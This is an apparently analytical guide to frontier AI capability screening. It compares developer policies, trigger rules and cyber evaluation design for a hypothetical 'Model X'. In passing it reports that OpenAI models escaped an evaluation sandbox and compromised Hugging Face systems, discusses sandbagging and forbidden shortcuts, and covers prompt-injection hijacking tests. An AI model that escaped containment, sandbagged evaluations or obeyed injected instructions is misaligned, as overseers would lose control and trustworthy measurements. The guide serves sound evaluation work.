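Microsoft uses general benchmarks as leading indicators, or early signs that a model may have a dangerous ability. It tests the six precursor abilities that the Model X team based its suite on. If a model shows what Microsoft calls "frontier capabilities", the company assesses it more deeply and rates its risk in each dangerous domain as low, medium, high or critical.

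The screening covers any model subject to the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft runs the benchmarks during and at the end of pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from text), after the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and before deployment. It repeats them at least every six months after that, because better tools and further training can improve a model after release.

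A developer that tests a model during training and finds an unexpected jump in capability can pause training, tighten security and book experts before releasing the model. The Model X team can test only the finished model, so it would not find such a jump until training was over.

Microsoft also screens models it fine-tunes, including other companies' models, if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation the original took, it assumes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

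That limit is high. A developer could teach a model a great deal about one field with a thousandth of the computation used for its original training, without triggering a new screening under this rule. A second rule partly fills the gap, but only for models that have already had a deeper assessment. Microsoft repeats that assessment after any material change in the risk, including significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous ability.

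Microsoft's framework gives no score at which a model counts as having frontier capabilities. The company can therefore adapt its judgment as benchmarks change, but outsiders can't check whether it treated two models alike.

A more serious problem is that if "frontier" means the best models available at the time, the bar rises every few months, whether or not the earlier models were safe. Model X is at about the level of GPT-5.2 Pro, which set a record on Epoch's index in December 2025. A year later, Model X would look unremarkable beside Claude Fable 5.2. But a model of equal ability could still do whatever GPT-5.2 Pro could do for an attacker in 2025. A moving bar is a sensible way to look for new dangers, but falling below it is a poor reason to clear an untested model.

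Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early sign of dangerous abilities for now, and plans to move towards testing those abilities directly as such tests improve. Results from cyberattack tests support that plan, since models pulled ahead in cyber skill while the general index stayed close to its trend.

### Direct tests and release stages

OpenAI already screens models with direct tests, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses general capability mostly to decide which models to include. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It also covers smaller updates that prove much more capable than expected, and big changes in how customers can use an existing model, such as permission to fine-tune it.

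OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, at a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.

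This method can catch a model that is average in general but unusually good at hacking, but only if someone includes that model in the testing. It also costs more than a general baseline and is hard for outsiders to replicate. OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, while the Model X team would run into the public product's safeguards in the fields being tested.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet EU and Californian rules, says that some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that passing them doesn't establish that a model has it. This is because the tests measure skills that are necessary for the ability but not sufficient. A model that can't find a simple software flaw probably can't run a whole attack, but a model could find the flaw and still fail at every later step. OpenAI has sometimes treated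 a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a three-stage process: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and public release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model can't advance without a safety review.

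In that process, an event triggers the review and a low benchmark score can't cancel it, so the company doesn't depend on general capability to predict danger. However, someone still has to decide how thorough the review should be, and a general capability baseline can help with that.

### Change since the last full test

A developer that has tested one model thoroughly may not need to repeat every test for a slightly better one. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, and ran a new assessment if the newer model was "notably more capable". This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. A model that met neither criterion needed no further testing unless the official in charge asked for it.

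Effective compute expresses an improvement in performance as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it, whether the improvement came from more chips or better algorithms. Suppose a developer knows from earlier models that ten times the computation adds 10 points to a coding score. If a new model scores 6 points higher, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4.

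The estimate can be very imprecise. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a 6-point gain has a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 10.3 points, which corresponds to 1.5 to 11 times the computation. Anthropic planned to narrow the range by combining many datasets in relevant fields such as coding and science. It described the measurement as an open research question.

The calendar criterion covers improvements that training computation doesn't capture. A model with fixed weights can become more useful when someone writes a better agent harness for it. Anthropic had no good measure of those gains, so it used the number of months elapsed instead.

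The six-month limit may often have been reached before a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a ninefold increase in effective compute per year to illustrate normal progress. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months.

Anthropic was right to compare each model with the last one it had fully assessed, and other developers who adopt the rule should do the same. Suppose a developer fully assesses one model, then releases five more, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. If it compares each release with its immediate predecessor, none reaches the fourfold threshold for a new assessment, even though the fifth has 243 times the effective compute of the assessed model. Comparing with the assessed model instead would trigger a new assessment at the second release, which has nine times that model's effective compute.

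The first version of the policy required testing every three months. Reviewing that first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It concluded that the short interval had led staff to test frequently but less thoroughly, and extended the interval to six months. A hurried test that underestimates a model can be worse than a late one, because people may rely on the result.

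Anthropic's current approach is less mechanical. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already publicly analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

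The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number, so the company's judgment has replaced the fourfold rule. The old rule called for a comprehensive set of tests, whereas the new one calls for a public argument about risk, with test results as part of the evidence. Outsiders can read and dispute that argument, which they couldn't do with an internal estimate of effective compute. But they can't tell in advance which models will get an analysis, and commercial pressure could lead a company to judge a model only moderately more capable when an analysis would be inconvenient.

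About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review won't examine whether Anthropic's judgments were correct.

### Comparison with a tested model

Under the rules so far, a developer runs deeper tests when something looks new or strong. A comparison rule instead requires these tests unless the developer can show that the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already had them. METR's template allows this argument even for developers that have moved on to its fuller measures. They can sometimes show that a model lacks an ability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that somebody has already evaluated.

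The EU's Code of Practice applies a similar idea to "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider that can show its model belongs in this category avoids some of the work, most importantly independent external evaluation. The comparison applies to one kind of risk at a time, and the provider must know the reference model well. The Model X team couldn't know a rival developer's closed model well enough to meet that requirement.

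A comparison rule has two main weaknesses. First, it depends on the original assessment, so a mistake about the reference model affects every model that a developer clears by comparison with it. Second, a developer that compares each new model only with the previous one could clear a long series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. To avoid this, the developer should compare each new model with the one that had the full tests.

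The reference model's safeguards also matter, because a new model of equal ability needs equally effective safeguards. The Model X team knows that Model X refuses some requests, but not how easily a determined user could get around the refusals.

### Adding a safety trigger

All these rules are meant to measure what a model can do, and the EU's AI Act also relies mainly on capability. It requires stricter testing for models with systemic risk, which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can add other models it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact.

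Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a capability trigger alone would miss some risky models, because a model below the frontier might still tend to deceive people or agree to help with an attack. He proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour directly. The JRC published the study as outside advice that doesn't represent its position or the Commission's.

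The proposal has two tiers. In the first, every general-purpose model takes a set of cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control, some of which would use simulated conversations with users. A model that stays below the capability limit and shows no warning signs is normally exempt from further testing. The others move to the second tier, which has more demanding tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model intended for a sensitive field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, goes straight to the second tier regardless of its scores.

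Vanschoren is right that capability and behaviour are different. In the test of phone-operating agents, two models did almost equally well on ordinary tasks, but one chose the safe action far more often. Using general capability to decide whether deeper testing was needed would have led to the same decision for both models.

But his first tier would miss some of the models he uses to justify it. He warns that a model with modest general scores might help someone carry out a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. The first tier includes no nuclear or cybersecurity tests, so such a model would pass unless it also showed signs of manipulation or loss of control, or its developer intended it for a sensitive field. METR's template handles this case better because it includes a few biology and security tests from the start. These tests are cheap, so combining the two approaches would add little to the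 cost of screening.

Vanschoren acknowledges that the safety tests are also immature. He leaves the thresholds to a group of experts from several disciplines and suggests updating the benchmarks every six months. Setting the thresholds will be difficult because many models fail more than 10% of the time on AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether models resist harmful requests. A strict limit there would send many models to the second tier, while a loose one would exempt nearly all of them.

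OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release, since much of the harm comes from organised campaigns. A company that sells models has an interest in doing fewer of these tests, but the argument is reasonable. A simulated conversation can show that a model will lie to one person, but this is weak evidence about whether someone could use the model to swing an election.

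The Model X team could add its own small safety trigger. For example, it could give Model X fifty ordinary office tasks, each with one tempting but forbidden shortcut. If the model took the shortcut in more than five tasks, the team would look more closely at loss of control, regardless of the capability scores. A good result wouldn't rule out deeper testing triggered by capability scores, because a well-behaved model can still help a malicious user.

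### Three rules for Model X

Suppose the team had to choose one of three rules before testing Model X.

The fixed-score rule requires focused tests if Model X scores at least 60% on the 400 questions. The change rule requires them if Model X is clearly stronger than the reference model, which was fully tested four months ago. "Clearly" means the whole 95% interval for Model X's lead is above zero. The comparison rule requires them unless the whole interval is below 5 points, the largest lead the team is willing to overlook.

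Model X scored 58%, so the fixed-score rule doesn't require more tests. The change rule doesn't require them either, because the interval starts at −0.3. The comparison rule does require them, because the interval extends to 8.3.

The change rule and the comparison rule give different results for the same interval because they place the burden of proof differently. The change rule requires focused tests only if someone shows that Model X is stronger, while the comparison rule requires them unless someone shows that it isn't much stronger. A small or noisy benchmark makes either one harder to show, so it leads to fewer tests under the change rule and more under the comparison rule. A developer that wanted to avoid focused tests could adopt the change rule and use a benchmark with very few questions.

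Anthropic's old fourfold criterion would have been even harder to meet. At the company's illustrative rate of progress and Epoch's 14 points a year, four times the effective compute corresponds to about 9 points on the index, or a lead of roughly 19 points on the team's benchmark. The conversion is crude, but Model X's lead is far smaller than that. However, if the reference model's last full test had been eight months ago, the calendar criterion's six-month limit would require new tests even though no score had changed.

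The team can work out how often each of its three rules would start focused tests. The table assumes that the reference model's true score is 54%, with a standard error of 2.5 points for Model X's score and 2.2 points for its lead:

| Model X's true lead | Fixed-score rule | Change rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.8% | 2.5% | 38% |
| 3 points | 12% | 28% | 85% |
| 6 points | 50% | 78% | 99% |

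In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models like Model X, 100 have a true lead of 6 points and are dangerous, while the other 900 have no lead and are harmless. Real danger doesn't follow general scores this neatly. The fixed-score rule would miss 50 dangerous models and waste about 7 tests on harmless ones. The change rule would miss 22 and waste about 23 tests. The comparison rule would miss only one but waste about 340 tests.

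Switching from the change rule to the comparison rule therefore adds about 15 wasted tests for each extra dangerous model found. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, that number would rise to about 160.

Whether that is too much depends on how much harm a missed danger could do. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a missed danger had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, and finding it in time would prevent that damage, the expected loss from missing it would be $200 million. That would pay for 2,000 focused tests at $100,000 each. The comparison rule would be worth its cost even if only one model in a hundred were dangerous.

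The calculation is less favourable for a small outside team. It can't add safeguards to Model X, and the public product may block the questions that would reveal a danger. If a focused test has only a one in ten chance of finding the danger and leading someone to act on it, its value falls by nine-tenths. With the other figures unchanged, there would be about 1,600 wasted tests for each success, which is still less than 2,000 but not by much. All these costs and probabilities are guesses, so such a team has good reason to look for cheaper ways to reduce the waste.

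Adding benchmark questions is one way to make the estimate of the lead more precise. With 965 questions instead of 400, its standard error falls from 2.2 to about 1.4 points. The comparison rule would then call for unnecessary testing of about 6% of models with no lead, down from 38%, and would still catch more than 99% of those with a 6-point lead. At a dollar an answer, asking both models the additional 565 questions would cost about $1,130, which is little compared with the cost of weeks of unnecessary expert work.

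The team has to include this second round in the rule from the start. If it adds questions only when it dislikes the result, and stops as soon as the interval looks reassuring, it will clear too many models. A suitable rule would be to ask 400 questions, add exactly 565 more if the upper end of the interval is above 5 points, and then decide using all 965. If Model X's lead remained at 4 points, the new interval would run from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. The team would then need to run focused tests under both the change rule and the comparison rule.

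Applying all three rules and then choosing among the results would be even worse. A model with a true lead of 6 points has a 50% chance of passing the fixed-score rule, so a team that accepted clearance from any one rule would miss at least half of such models, however strict the comparison rule was.

None of the three rules covers Model X's most unusual result, its 45% score on the software benchmark GSO. With a rule based only on the 400 questions or on an overall average, the team would miss this result. The team should therefore set a separate limit for each ability, as METR does. Model X would have crossed a 40% limit on GSO.

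Software skill is the best available predictor of cyber skill, so the team should start a cyber evaluation without waiting for more questions. For the other domains, it can run the extra 565 questions first. If the upper end of the interval is still above 5 points, it should test those domains too, starting with the ones in which Model X refuses least.

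## Using the baseline to plan and read the focused tests

The Model X team has decided to run a cyber evaluation and can use the model's baseline to help design it. Model X has an index value of 155 overall and about 161 on the software benchmark GSO. Before testing, the team should use both numbers to write down the cyber scores it expects, so it can recognise a surprising result.

### Choosing domains and tasks

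Cybersecurity comes first because Model X is unusually good at programming and because skill alone is nearly enough to cause harm in this field. CSIS notes that cyber operations take place entirely online, whereas making a pathogen or a nuclear weapon still takes materials and facilities that a model can't supply. Automated AI research comes second because it also depends on software skill.

The baseline barely helps rank biology and chemistry, because the team deliberately left out questions on them. Before putting these domains last, the team should try thirty or forty questions in each. If Model X refuses most of them, more questions won't help, and the team should ask the developer for better access.

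A developer with an unreleased model might run the tests in a different order. The Frontier Model Forum advises testing earlier for autonomy and deception because a model with these capabilities could cause trouble inside the company. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release. Model X is already on sale, so the team should prioritize testing for misuse.

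The team then needs tasks of the right difficulty, because it learns little if Model X passes them all or fails them all. CAISI uses a scale like Epoch's, but rates individual tasks and gives them all the same slope. On this scale, a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If P is the chance of success, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the task matches the model's level. If the task is 400 points harder, the chance of success is 9% and the product falls to 0.083, so the team would need three of these tasks to learn as much as from one at the model's level. If the tasks were 800 points harder, it would need about 25.

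Results for similar models show which tests are likely to fit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's benchmark of difficult security puzzles. The table sets Epoch's general index values beside cyber scores from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI:

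| Model | General index value | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | – | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 32% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 41% | 71% |

A straight line from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 predicts that a model at 155 would score about 27% on ExploitBench. If cyber skill follows Model X's software value of 161, a line from GLM-5.2 through GPT-5.5 predicts about 47%. Both predictions are in the useful range. CyScenarioBench looks like a worse choice, because Model X's general value predicts a score of only about 7% on it.

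ExploitBench also gives partial credit, which makes a poor result more informative. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models reached it on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 would have scored zero if only complete successes counted, but with partial credit it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so stronger models could still score higher.

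One benchmark isn't enough to measure a model's cyber capability. In a table published by NIST, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on CVE-Bench (66.7 and 65.6), but on Cybench GPT-5 scored 73.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored only 46.9. An evaluator who had run only CVE-Bench would have judged the two models about equally capable.

The team should also include about ten easy tasks and ten very hard ones. The easy tasks help expose refusals and broken tools, and the hard ones make it possible to measure a result far above the prediction.

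### Settings, elicitation and access

The team can carry over the model version, the reasoning effort and the logging of refusals and stop codes from the baseline to the focused tests, but it may have to change the agent software. CAISI used the standard agent from UK AISI's Inspect harness for most agent tasks, but tuned it for ExploitBench to match the benchmark's official version. Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt its developer recommends.

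Web search should stay off. NIST reports that when CAISI reviewed transcripts from Cybench's 40 tasks, it found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a task using an answer or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which o3 did.

The team should run the reference model in the new harness as well, because published scores may not be comparable. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

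The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators put as much into elicitation as relevant attackers realistically could. If a model is only slightly better than one already tested, evaluators may be able to use earlier work to estimate the gain. A large jump in capability calls for new experiments. Model X is close to GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 overall, so a few days of tuning with an established agent is a reasonable start. Its software result justifies more effort on cyber than on the other domains.

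The team can also work out whether further elicitation could change its decision. Suppose it has decided to run a threat simulation if the model scores at least 50% on ExploitBench, and past work suggests that good elicitation adds up to 15 points. If the first score is 27%, the team could fix obvious faults and stop, because even 42% would be below the threshold. If the first score is 40%, it should continue elicitation. If it is 55%, the team can move straight to the simulation.

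UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives an idea of the cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.6 through a simulated corporate network cost roughly $85 with a limit of 100 million tokens, so ten runs would cost about $850. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task on tasks that both it and GLM-5.2 always solved, so 70 such tasks would cost about $1,060. Harder tasks would probably cost more.

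If Model X's safeguards block much of the cyber test, the team's most useful request is for a version without them, because more elicitation effort won't remove a safety filter. If the team suspects sandbagging, it should ask to fine-tune the model. If it suspects that Model X memorised the solutions to GSO, it should ask about the training data.

The EU's Code of Practice may help the team make its case. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the code's examples of adequate access for independent evaluators, which include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. But the code binds only developers that have signed it, and a team with an ordinary customer account has no clear right to such access. Even CAISI tested its American reference models with their trained refusals still active, although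 system-level safeguards were switched off.

### Isolating the tests

According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Other frontier models have since escaped from controlled cyber evaluations.

The baseline gives the team an idea of how strictly to isolate the test machines. Kimi K3, whose general index value is only about 2 points above Model X's, finished the 32-step simulated attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The team should assume that Model X could do the same to anything the test machines can reach.

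The model's commands should run on disposable machines with no route to the internet or the team's own network, and with no real passwords or keys. The harness should run outside those machines and pass text between them and the developer's API. The team should turn off any tools that run on the developer's servers, such as a hosted command line, because isolating the disposable machines doesn't isolate those tools. Someone should watch the long runs and be able to stop them. A team that can't arrange all this should use written questions and accept a less informative test.

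### Reading the two results together

The team should define "high" and "low" before it sees the cyber scores. For general capability, a cautious threshold for cyber would be an index value of 150, because GLM-5.2, which has a value of 152, got about a third of the way through "The Last Ones". For dangerous capability, the threshold is the score that would trigger the next test. If a score's interval crosses its threshold, the team should treat the score as high.

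| | Low dangerous-capability score | High dangerous-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Low general capability | This supports a claim of inability. Check that the model can do the easy tasks and that a stronger model passes the same test. | The model may be a specialist, or the questions may have leaked. Read the successful runs and test again with new, private tasks. |
| High general capability | Suspect refusals, weak elicitation or sandbagging before inability. Count refusals, repair the harness and ask for a version without safeguards. | Ask domain experts what still stands in an attacker's way, then run a bottleneck test or a threat simulation. |

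Low scores on both the baseline and the focused test are convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the focused test could have detected it. If a model solves none of 30 independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 10%. If a stronger reference model solves 15 of the same tasks, the result is good evidence that the new model is weaker. If the reference model also solves none, the tasks were probably too hard. The results also apply only to a model working alone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an attacker could combine two models, one good at generating ideas and the other at working out the details.

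Refusals are the easiest explanation to check when a generally strong model gets a low cyber score. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, couldn't finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test for the same reason.

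Suppose the team expects Model X to solve 46 of 100 security puzzles, as Opus 4.6 would, but it solves only 15. If safeguards blocked 35 others, Model X could have solved anywhere from 15 to 50 without them, so refusals could explain the whole shortfall. If safeguards blocked only five, it could have solved at most 20, and the team should look for faults in the tools and prompts. If the score stays low after repairs, the team should consider sandbagging. The model may also lack the skill, perhaps because its developer removed security material from the training data, but that becomes the best explanation only after the team has investigated the others.

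The team has to count refusals separately for each kind of test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-development tasks of up to 300 turns each. An evaluator who had seen only the responses to those requests would have expected the safeguards to interfere with the exploit tasks.

When a generally weak model gets a high dangerous-capability score, evaluators need to read the transcripts to see whether it looked up the answers, and try new tasks to see whether it had memorised them. If neither check explains the score, the model is probably a specialist. Models trained on genomes are one example. In a 2026 study that CSIS describes, researchers used them to generate thousands of candidate viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The study needed expert researchers and extensive laboratory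 screening, so it doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

Some specialists also have good general scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but its biggest gains over GLM-5.2 in the company's own tests were in agentic coding and cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. The table would group GLM-5.3 with the models that are strong at both, even though it is a specialist, so the team should also compare each dangerous-capability score with the score that the baseline predicts.

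High scores on both are a reason to run tests closer to real harm. These tests can produce very different results. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models had no significant effect on how many novices finished the core tasks. The novices faced obstacles beyond writing a protocol.

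Kimi K3's results show the opposite risk. An evaluator who considered running code through a browser flaw the essential bottleneck would have been reassured by the model's score of 0 out of 41. Yet the model completed a whole simulated attack, because the network was deliberately built with a path that apparently didn't require that skill. In cybersecurity, where a simulation can cost less than a thousand dollars, the team should run one even if Model X fails a bottleneck test. In biology, a simulation takes months of laboratory work, so testing the bottlenecks first makes more sense.

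### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is one of the most detailed published examples of general and focused tests on the same model. CAISI ran an 8-bit quantized version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, since Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check the setup, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition. It queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs.

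Its results for nine capability benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Domain | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | ExploitBench | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Software | PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
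| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

PortBench is a private CAISI benchmark in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Models had a budget of a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half that on SWE-bench Verified. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeats, count for an additional 2%. On ExploitBench, models could send up to 300 messages per task.

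GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. It was therefore about six months behind the American models in general capability and about four months behind in cybersecurity.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events or documents. None of 31 public attacks worked, and the model withstood more rounds of automated attack than the other open models tested, though fewer than the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were right, so this test measures the model's safeguards rather than its knowledge of biology.

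An evaluator who relied on the science and mathematics scores would have chosen the wrong reference model. GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Opus 4.8 on three of the five benchmarks in those fields, but Opus 4.8 scored nearly 80% higher on ExploitBench. Most of the science and mathematics benchmarks are saturated, so they barely separate the models.

Software skill was also an imperfect guide to cyber skill. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 18 points below the 60% that Opus 4.6 got in CAISI's May evaluation, yet CAISI rates the two models as similar in cybersecurity. This is only modest evidence against using software skill to predict cyber skill, because it comes from a single benchmark and GLM-5.2's score has a standard error of 4.5 points. It is still a good reason to test Model X's cyber skill directly, even if its GSO result was due to chance.

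The assessment presents overall capability first, then cyber, hijacking and safeguards, but doesn't say what order CAISI ran the tests in. Nothing in it indicates that the general results influenced the choice or difficulty of the cyber tasks. In May, CAISI had said it committed to its whole suite in advance when testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. The general results therefore don't seem to have influenced the focused tests.

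The two levels may not be independent. CAISI says it calculated the overall level from 15 benchmarks, and the assessment lists exactly 15 capability benchmarks, including four on cyber. If those are the same 15, strong cyber results would have raised GLM-5.2's overall level. The Model X team should keep cyber tasks out of any general score it uses to predict cyber results.

A fixed suite helps a government institute like CAISI compare many models over time. If CAISI gave weaker models easier tasks, it would need extra work to put all the models on one scale. Fixing the suite also protects the result from selective reporting. V4 Pro performed roughly as well as models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, on CAISI's suite. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models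 with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. A small team can get most of these benefits by running a fixed core of tasks on every model and adding tasks matched to each model's predicted level.

### UK AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to find out how far the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity. It used 70 short tasks at four levels: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each model also attempted longer attacks on simulated networks, including ten runs on "The Last Ones".

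On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's benchmarks, which makes that comparison more convincing.

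DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's result on short tasks would therefore have overstated its ability to attack a network on its own. UK AISI can't tell from the runs whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

A general baseline could help separate these explanations. If Model X completes office tasks with hundreds of tool calls but stalls on "The Last Ones", the more likely cause is a missing security skill. If it also loses track of long office tasks, the problem may be planning, and a better agent harness might help it get further. UK AISI didn't use a baseline in this way. It chose the two models because they were candidates for the most cyber-capable open model, and it reported no general scores in its analysis.

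UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. A four-month lag in cybersecurity doesn't imply the same lag in biology. Likewise, a weak cyber result for Model X would be no reason to cancel the biology tests.

### What to report and when to repeat

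The team's report should make clear what the team tested, how, and how far to trust the result. For both the baseline and the focused tests, it should give the exact model name, the dates, the team's level of access to the model, the safeguards in force, the harness, the reasoning effort, the token budgets and the number of attempts. It should also give the number of refusals and the reference models' scores on the same tasks. The team should publish its written predictions and its rule for deeper testing, with the date it finalized each one.

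For dangerous capabilities, CSIS adds that evaluators should state the harmful outcome, the kind of attacker, what that attacker already has, and which obstacle the model weakens. They should also state which physical and human obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders. CSIS recommends disclosing enough for an audit without publishing instructions that would help someone misuse the model.

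The team's main finding might read: *Through its public API in December 2026, Model X scored 24% on ExploitBench, with a range of 24–39% once refusals are counted. Its general capability predicted 27% and its software score predicted 47%. We did not test a version without safeguards, so this result does not rule out greater cyber ability. We have not tested biology or chemistry.*

The report should also have an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing some margin for better elicitation or treating results as valid for a limited time, because users often find better prompts and tools soon after a release. Six months, the interval Microsoft uses for its general benchmarks, is a reasonable maximum for Model X. Three months would be safer for cybersecurity, where agent tools are improving quickly.

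Evaluators should repeat the tests sooner if the developer releases a new version, loosens the safeguards, allows fine-tuning, adds a tool or publishes the weights. They should also do so if someone builds a harness that greatly improves the scores of similar models, or uses Model X in a real attack. A mistake in the reference model's evaluation is another reason to repeat the tests, because it would undermine every conclusion based on the comparison.

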